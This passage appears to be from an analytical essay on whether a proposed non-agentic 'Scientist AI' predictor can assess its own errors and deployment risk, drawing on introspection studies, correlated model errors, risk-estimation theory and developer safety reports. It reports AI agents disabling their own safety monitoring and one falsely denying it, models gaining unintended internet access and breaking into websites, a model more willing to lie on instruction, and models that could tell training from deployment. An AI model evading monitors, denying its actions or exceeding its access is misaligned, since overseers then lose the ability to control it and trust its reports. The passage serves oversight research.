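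Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training that included no questions about itself. It then predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old behaviour, at 35.4% against 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating facts learned earlier.

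The advantage appeared only on a narrow range of questions. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the question was about a long response, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which is much closer to what a regulator cares about than the second letter of an animal. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

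Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the feature. If so, the method would not help find mistakes. A predictor that missed a genetic trait when it rated compound C would miss it again in the simulation, and would correctly predict that it would say 3%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better without looking inward. They tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. To address the objection, they included near-twins, which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence a model gave the higher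 probability as text, then asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's.

A model's verdicts on sentences matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar models, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of similar models. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result. Even within one model, the correlation between its verdicts and its probabilities never exceeded 0.25. This is a reason for caution about checking Q by asking it about its own workings. The evidence is not decisive, since the models had not been trained to describe themselves, and Song and colleagues allow that larger or closed models might do better.

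Other results are mixed. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether they had produced a text at a high or low temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models that had no special training for it, though the ability did not readily transfer between tasks. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability but with different training data, and found that each was slightly better at predicting which questions it could answer itself. This result is only a hint, but it is more useful because it concerns whether a model's answers are right, whereas most of the later experiments concern what a model will say.

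### Noticing a change inside the network

In another group of experiments, researchers change something inside a network and ask the model whether it noticed. They know the correct answer because they made the change. Lindsey (2026) used this method at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it read a request to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference represented that word's concept. He added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

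At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injected concepts also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

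Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and a model's denial of a disturbance is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose a model reports a disturbance in 20% of the cases where there is one and never otherwise. A regulator who thinks a disturbance is as likely as not, and is then told there is none, should raise the probability of no disturbance only from 50% to 56%. A report of a disturbance, however, would be strong evidence of one. Base models did worse, with many false alarms and no net success, so the further training that Scientist AI would skip may be what brings out the ability.

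The LawZero experiment mentioned earlier uses disturbances with no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one sentence, either by setting some to zero at random (dropout) or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, all the models were right at least about 80% of the time once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. The models were not just picking whichever sentence looked odd, because across a range of strengths at which they could find the disturbance, they still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly more than 95% of the time, including when the answer was the undisturbed sentence.

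When the models were given a single sentence and a yes-or-no question, their false alarm rates were at most 12.6%. At the highest strengths, most of them reported dropout in at least 66% of cases and noise in at least 95.9%. Olmo 3.1 rarely answered yes, although it was good at picking the disturbed sentence out of two, so a model can evidently have information that it gives in reply to one question but not another. Naming the type of disturbance was much harder, and only two Qwen models became more accurate at it as both types grew stronger.

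The base version of Olmo 3.1 could already locate the disturbance better than chance, so a predictor without reward training might have this ability too. Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model that recognises dropout might therefore be able to tell training from real use and behave differently in each. They conclude that developers should make sure a model cannot tell the two apart.

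Locating a disturbance requires less self-knowledge than it seems, according to Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave Olmo models nine sentences, disturbed one, and compared how well the model and a very simple probe could identify it. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Early in training, the probe already scored 98.3%, while the model's answers were still no better than chance. Even in an untrained network, the probe scored 37.2%, when chance is 11%. A disturbance is easy to detect, and a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

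The model's answers also depended heavily on where the disturbance entered. When the researchers moved it from the first layer to a slightly later one, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. An inspector with access to the network would do better to use a probe than to ask the model. But Rubin and colleagues trained their probe on hundreds of examples with known answers, and a regulator has no such set for errors that nobody planted. A probe may also fail to detect that the Explainer never proposed a theory, such as the genetic trait, because that omission doesn't disturb the network's activations.

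### Whether models make the same mistakes

A second copy of a predictor, or another company's model, might catch an error that the predictor misses. A copy is at a disadvantage because it is likely to rate the same wrong answers as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, and that models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

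Different models also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If each question had three wrong options and models picked among them at random, they would agree only a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but majority voting was a poor way to find it.

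Models sold by different companies may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses several hundred models on public leaderboards. Two of them, one from Google and one from the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. If a regulator wants a checker as capable as the predictor, the best ones available may therefore be the most likely to repeat the predictor's mistakes.

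The evidence closest to the predictor's own work comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. Among human forecasters, such correlations are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Events that nobody could have foreseen push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, but they affect people as well as models, so the difference probably reflects the models' shared data and methods. The earlier illustration of a second copy assumed a correlation of 0.5 between missed dangers. That looks optimistic for two copies of one network if models from separate companies make errors this similar.

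### Admitting what happened

A model that has accurate information about itself may still not report it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The denial came from a GPT-6 Astra agent on 6 October, in reply to the programmer it was working for (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and it had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

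The question to that agent was far easier than any about compound C, because it concerned the agent's own recent action and the true answer was yes. The agent may have lost track of what it had done, or it may have concealed it, and nobody could tell which from the denial alone. OpenAI could correct the record only because it had evidence besides the agent's answer.

Developers could try to train a model to confess by giving it a separate reward for an accurate account of what it did wrong. But graders can only check that account against the misconduct they know about. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training runs contain misconduct and graders find 60 of those cases. In the other 40, they would reward a false denial as if it were true. Training on those runs could teach the model to confess to what graders can find and deny the rest. Developers could plant the misconduct so that graders know every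 case, but planted faults may be easier for the model to report than unintended ones.

### What carries over to a predictor without goals

The false denial is the weakest evidence about Scientist AI, because it came from an agent with a task to finish and the means to act, and the predictor would have neither. The overconfidence of chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it seems to come from reward training, which the predictor would not have.

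Other failures, including shared mistakes, can occur even if a model has no goal. In 2022, the models that misjudged what they knew on unfamiliar tasks were base models with one extra output trained to be accurate. Michael and colleagues note that noise alone could produce the hard-easy effect in people. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will fall too little when questions become harder and rise too little when they become easier. Q would have the same problem on any question whose difficulty it had not learned to judge in training.

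The experiments on introspection are the hardest to apply to Q. Base models could locate noise but could not name injected concepts, and neither skill is the same as knowing that an answer is wrong. Also, no language model has had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose for Q.

Experiments on a small version of the predictor could settle much of this. Developers would choose problems simple enough for a computer to calculate P_n exactly, such as one with a few hundred possible theories about an invented drug. They would train 100 networks normally and another 100 with an Explainer that never proposes one important theory. Each network would estimate the probability of toxicity for 1,000 drugs and give a range that it considers 90% likely to contain P_n. The developers would exclude some types of drug from training, because earlier models misjudged their own answers on types of problem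 they hadn't been trained on.

If the ranges are sound, about 900 out of 1,000 should contain P_n. Suppose 900 do for the normal networks but only 600 do for the faulty ones, and the faulty networks' ranges are just as narrow. The regulator then can't use the range to tell a good network from a bad one, and should ignore it. If the faulty networks instead give much wider ranges for the drugs they misjudge, the range helps reveal that a theory is missing and is worth asking for.

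The near-twins from the grammar study would allow a second comparison, in which each network also estimates the errors of a twin that differs only in its random starting point. If a network predicts its twin's errors as accurately as its own, its estimates reflect how hard the questions are. Those estimates could still help the regulator, but another network could supply them just as well.

This test uses P_n as its standard, so it can't detect errors in P_n itself. To detect those, the developers would have to generate the invented drugs' effects from a theory that none of the networks can express, then compare the forecasts with what happens to the invented patients. A predictor with two theories failed on the fair coin, which suggests that the networks would keep reporting narrow ranges while their forecasts failed.

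## Whether the predictor can estimate the catastrophe risk of its own deployment

Experiments with invented drugs can show how well a predictor judges its own figures, because the developers know the right answers. The predictor's answer to the regulator's other question, whether deploying it would make a catastrophe more likely, is harder to check. People will either deploy it or not, and will never see what would have happened otherwise.

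### Compared with what

The regulator has to name a harm, a period and an alternative to deployment before anyone can estimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues consider, for example, the harm of a deployed system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. That harm cannot happen if nobody deploys the system, so defining it this way guarantees that withholding the system looks safer. The regulator should instead ask about the risk of any AI system escaping human control. The period matters because a risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 2% over ten years.

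The choice of alternative can reverse the answer. Suppose the harm has a 2% chance of happening within ten years if the regulator and similar agencies deploy the predictor.

| What happens instead of deployment | Risk of H without deployment | Change due to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies rely on human reviewers | 1.5% | +0.5 points |
| Agencies install the system, but it withholds every answer | 1.6% | +0.4 points |
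| Agencies test for another year, then deploy | 1.8% | +0.2 points |
| A rival releases a similar predictor with no guardrail | 3% | −1 point |
| Agencies use an AI agent with goals of its own | 4% | −2 points |

All five comparisons could be correct. A developer applying for a licence would prefer the last two, so the regulator should choose the alternative used in the comparison, and it should be what would happen if the regulator refused the licence.

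AI companies face the same choice when they assess their own models. According to thezvi's blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, given that other developers exist. Marginal risk alone can mislead. Suppose ten companies each release a similar agent, and any one of them is enough to raise the risk from 1% to 4%. Each company can truthfully report that its own release adds no risk, since the other nine would have raised it anyway.

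Bengio and colleagues compare the guarded system with the alternative in the second row of the table, a system that returns "no prediction" to every query. This isolates the effect of the answers but leaves out harms that come from the system's existence. For example, if thieves could steal the network's weights in either case, the theft counts on both sides and cancels out. The measure also counts any reduction in risk as zero, so it can't show that deployment would do some good.

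To fill in the table itself, the predictor would have to model the effects of its answers. Otherwise, it may report no increase in risk whatever the truth. Even then, a question can't refer to its own released answer, so the estimate would have to leave out the answer to the deployment question, which may be the most influential one. The predictor could in principle estimate the effect of the remaining answers, but it would have to forecast years of answers it has not yet given.

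### What the safety theorem bounds

Bengio and colleagues do not ask the predictor to estimate the catastrophe risk of its own deployment. Their main theorem (5.26) instead puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

Under this definition, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, chosen by people, compared with withholding every answer. With A_safe at 0.7, a predictor can roughly double the odds of H, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%, without counting as dangerous.

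Training starts from random numbers and involves further randomness along the way, so different runs produce different networks. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, the score for how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. It then uses two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem says that at every step of training,

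P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. More generally, if the share in each band is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

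The paper describes the theorem as just algebra once C_bad is granted. The dispute is over whether the two quantities are small. LawZero announced that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", and this is one of them.

#### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. To let this happen to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 crucial turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

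An appendix gives a geometric version. Suppose a predictor's errors can point in 10,000 independent directions, and 100 of those matter for H. If the errors point in a random direction, on average 1% of their squared size falls in those 100. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 5% does is below 10^−89. But according to the paper, this advantage could disappear if the training loss barely penalises the errors that matter for H.

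They also say that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The point about independence matters a great deal because a single omission can produce thousands of matching mistakes. A guardrail whose Explainer never proposes that users might slowly become dependent on a chatbot would misjudge most of the 10,000 turns in the same way. If one predictor in 100 had this blind spot, the relevant share would be close to 1%. The theorem excludes isolated honest mistakes, but it defines "dangerous" by the harm, not the motive, so a predictor with this blind spot could count as dangerous.

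#### Why training might not favour them

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for bringing about H. Dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident, if some feature that training responds to, such as the size of the weight updates, happened to be correlated with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by checking, among predictors with similar losses, whether such features can be used to identify the ones that belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group.

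Training does not reward H, which is a good reason to doubt that it would search for a schemer, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would favour blind spots. A network may learn common patterns well before it learns rare ones, and the ways advice leads to catastrophe are presumably rare in the data. The designers try to counter this by requiring substantial training on questions about harm, but those questions help only with the dangers they cover.

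The paper states that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, and proposes that testers search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it, because the testers might have searched badly or sampled too few. Random networks also almost never have a low loss, so the low-loss bands, which matter most, are the hardest to sample. The paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics to sample them. A further problem is that the definition of danger uses the ideal posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real deployment.

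### When many safe answers add up

A risk could remain even if training succeeded completely, so that Q matched the ideal posterior on every query and the guardrail judged every release correctly. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and a thousand answers that each pass may together do a lot of harm.

Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.1%, and each release adds 0.01 to its log-odds. The first release raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.101%, which almost any guardrail would allow. If the effects of 1,000 releases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, from −6.9 to 3.1, and the probability of H reaches about 96%. With the threshold of 0.3 from the earlier example, 23 releases just under the limit would raise the risk to about 50%.

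The guardrail wouldn't detect this accumulation. After 500 releases the risk would be about 13%, and the guardrail would use that 13% as the background risk for release 501.

Real effects need not simply add up. A thousand answers about the same toxin might do little more harm than the first. But an answer that names a dangerous chemical and another that explains how to buy its ingredients might each add 0.01 on their own and 2 together. If the scaffold keeps a record of earlier queries, the guardrail may catch the second answer. That record would need to cover all users, since the two questions could come from different accounts.

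Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption, that the ideal guarded system stays within A_safe over its whole deployment. They say this does not follow from the rule for single answers, and that somebody has to check or assume it for each harm and each way of using the system. Their fallback argument, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small, also relies on this assumption. In that argument, Q approaches the ideal posterior with enough computation, so the deployed system ends up as safe as the ideal one, which is reassuring only if the ideal one is safe.

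One remedy the paper mentions is to divide A_safe among the releases. Dividing 0.7 evenly over 1,000 releases allows each one to raise the log-odds by 0.0007. The 3% figure for compound C raised them by 0.18 in the earlier example, so the guardrail would have to withhold it. If the guardrail instead subtracted each answer's increase from the amount remaining, it could release that figure, but after three answers of that size too little would remain for a fourth. Resetting the amount for each session would keep the system useful but remove the limit on the total across sessions. The paper leaves these designs to future work, and a workable one probably has to distinguish harms that accumulate from harms that overlap.

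### When the estimate is smaller than the chance of a mistake

Suppose the regulator asks the predictor anyway, and it answers that the risk of H with deployment is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply adopt such a figure. A risk calculation gives the probability of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. The regulator wants the probability of disaster, which also depends on what happens if the reasoning is flawed:

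P(H) = P(H | sound) × P(sound) + P(H | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the predictor estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the predictor revised its estimate to one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

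A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a model of retractions in biomedical journals, that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors should be higher. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though such mistakes can kill.

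Physicists' arguments about the safety of particle colliders are a closer parallel. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up, an influential analysis put the risk of creating a planet-destroying particle below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it reported. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can observe only a planet that has survived, however dangerous the laws of physics are. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was still true despite the flaw.

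Some estimates are so small that they mean almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that it would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small. A court or regulator can infer from such a figure that the analysts found no danger, but the remaining risk depends on how good their argument is.

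#### Which mistakes the predictor could allow for

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. More computation mainly helps a predictor reduce calculation errors. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

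The regulator could ask the predictor to include the chance that it is flawed, but Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for its own possible failure, because that takes a further argument about the first. The 1% chance of a flaw therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as how often experts have found serious errors in comparable safety arguments. The one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is even harder to justify, because, as Ord and colleagues admit, people have very little idea how large the risk is if a safety argument fails.

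Uncertainty could lower a risk estimate of 40% as easily as raise it, but it can raise an estimate of one in a million much more than lower it, because that estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

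That answer matters for deployment because the regulator is comparing two risks, and a flaw in the predictor's reasoning affects both. Suppose the risk of catastrophe given such a flaw is one in 1,000 with deployment and one in 2,000 without. A 1% chance of a flaw then adds only 5 in a million to the difference between the two risks. If the alternative is to leave dangerous AI agents unchecked, the possibility of a flaw might count in favour of deployment. Allowing for a flaw is therefore a reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate, but it does not automatically favour withholding the system.

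#### A second argument

A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. The analysis of black holes that Mangano co-wrote used three arguments. Several physical theories imply that any black hole made in the collider would vanish at once. If black holes didn't vanish, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done damage. If they were stable but kept no charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

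Suppose a second argument also puts the catastrophe risk of deploying the predictor at one in a million and has its own 1% chance of being flawed. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. If their flaws have a correlation of 0.5, the total risk is still about 6 in a million. A second run of the same predictor would help even less.

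### How much testing can show

The regulator might hope to replace these arguments with tests. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n representative trials with no failures, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

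A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. For the theorem's R_shell, each trial is an entire predictor, so showing that fewer than one in a billion are dangerous would require sampling about three billion networks from one band of loss and finding none dangerous. The regulator has even less evidence about catastrophe itself. If each year of operation counts as one trial, ten years without a disaster show only that the yearly risk is below about 26%.

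The rule also assumes that someone would notice a failure. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company discovered three break-ins at real websites only in a later review. If those were independent trials, a developer that had noticed no failures would have put the limit at about 2 in 100,000. Counting the three break-ins raises it to about 5.5 in 100,000.

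Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate on minor disasters that the same reasoning predicts, since smaller harms are easier to count. If the predictor expects 20 cases a year in which a released answer contributes to an injury, and hospitals report 60, the regulator has good reason to distrust its estimate for catastrophes too. A match would be less informative, because catastrophes may happen in ways that minor accidents don't. thezvi raises a similar worry about agents, which might adopt a harmful strategy only once they are capable enough for it to work. The Scientist AI predictor is supposed to have no strategies, but thousands of agencies relying on it could still fail together in a way that no single agency's record would reveal.

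Pooling records would help with both problems. Lu and Bengio argue that no single organisation or country sees enough near misses and failures to identify every new risk, so they propose common formats for combining evidence across organisations. They also propose monitoring that receives a copy of a system's actions through a one-way channel and reports to people separately, so that the monitored system cannot edit the count of its own failures.

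### How developers use models to review safety evidence

Anthropic already asks its models to review its safety assessments. For the August 2026 Risk Report, it gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. The review called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also removed all details of an incident that the review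 described as among the most informative about the model's alignment.

Claude's praise is weak evidence, since a faulty model might well have given it too. The criticisms are more useful, because employees don't have to trust Claude to check whether the mechanism failed. Anthropic called them fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address the first two in more detail. A regulator could use Scientist AI the same way, by asking it where the safety evidence is weakest and then sending people to check.

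The task Anthropic set was also much narrower than estimating a risk. A model that compares a report with the company's records can find what the report leaves out, but it may miss what the company never thought to examine. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic did not consider the platforms where contractors rate and test its models as a source of risk. For 11 months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access to them and produced around 133 million exchanges. A model with access to the code might have found the setting that switched the filters off, but only if somebody had asked it to look there.

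Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations its staff read, but it still raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. Ord and colleagues recommend the same adjustment, but with numbers instead of words. Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment to "low" because of uncertainty, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi would lean towards "medium", and doubts that the three labels have strict definitions. Without definitions, a regulator can't tell how large this disagreement is, or compare either rating with the risk of an alternative.

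Tests are also becoming less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, continues the practice of asking Claude by including its review of the alignment assessment. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to say things it knows are false when instructed to, if it judges the harm to be low. Readers of a model's review therefore need to know which model wrote it and what instructions it had.

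### When somebody else has to check

Anthropic also uses human reviewers from outside the company. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of harmful autonomous actions by the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. They published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. METR (March 2026) later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text.

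Outside reviewers can question a company's argument as well as its evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not object to how Anthropic's February report presented the available evidence, but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A reviewer who was asked only to check the report against the company's files could have missed this and approved the report. METR published its original review alongside one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

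These reviews still start from a case the developer wrote. An independent assessor of Scientist AI would need to choose which harm to assess and which alternative to compare with deployment, since a developer who chooses both can make almost any system look beneficial. The assessor would also need to choose some of the tests and see the records of failures.

Anthropic's compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for testing by external evaluators. Their findings contribute to the company's decision to launch a model, although Anthropic runs most of the evaluations itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can require an external review of a Risk Report but did not require one for the August report. In drug approval, by contrast, the manufacturer usually runs the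 trials but does not decide whether anyone else will examine them.
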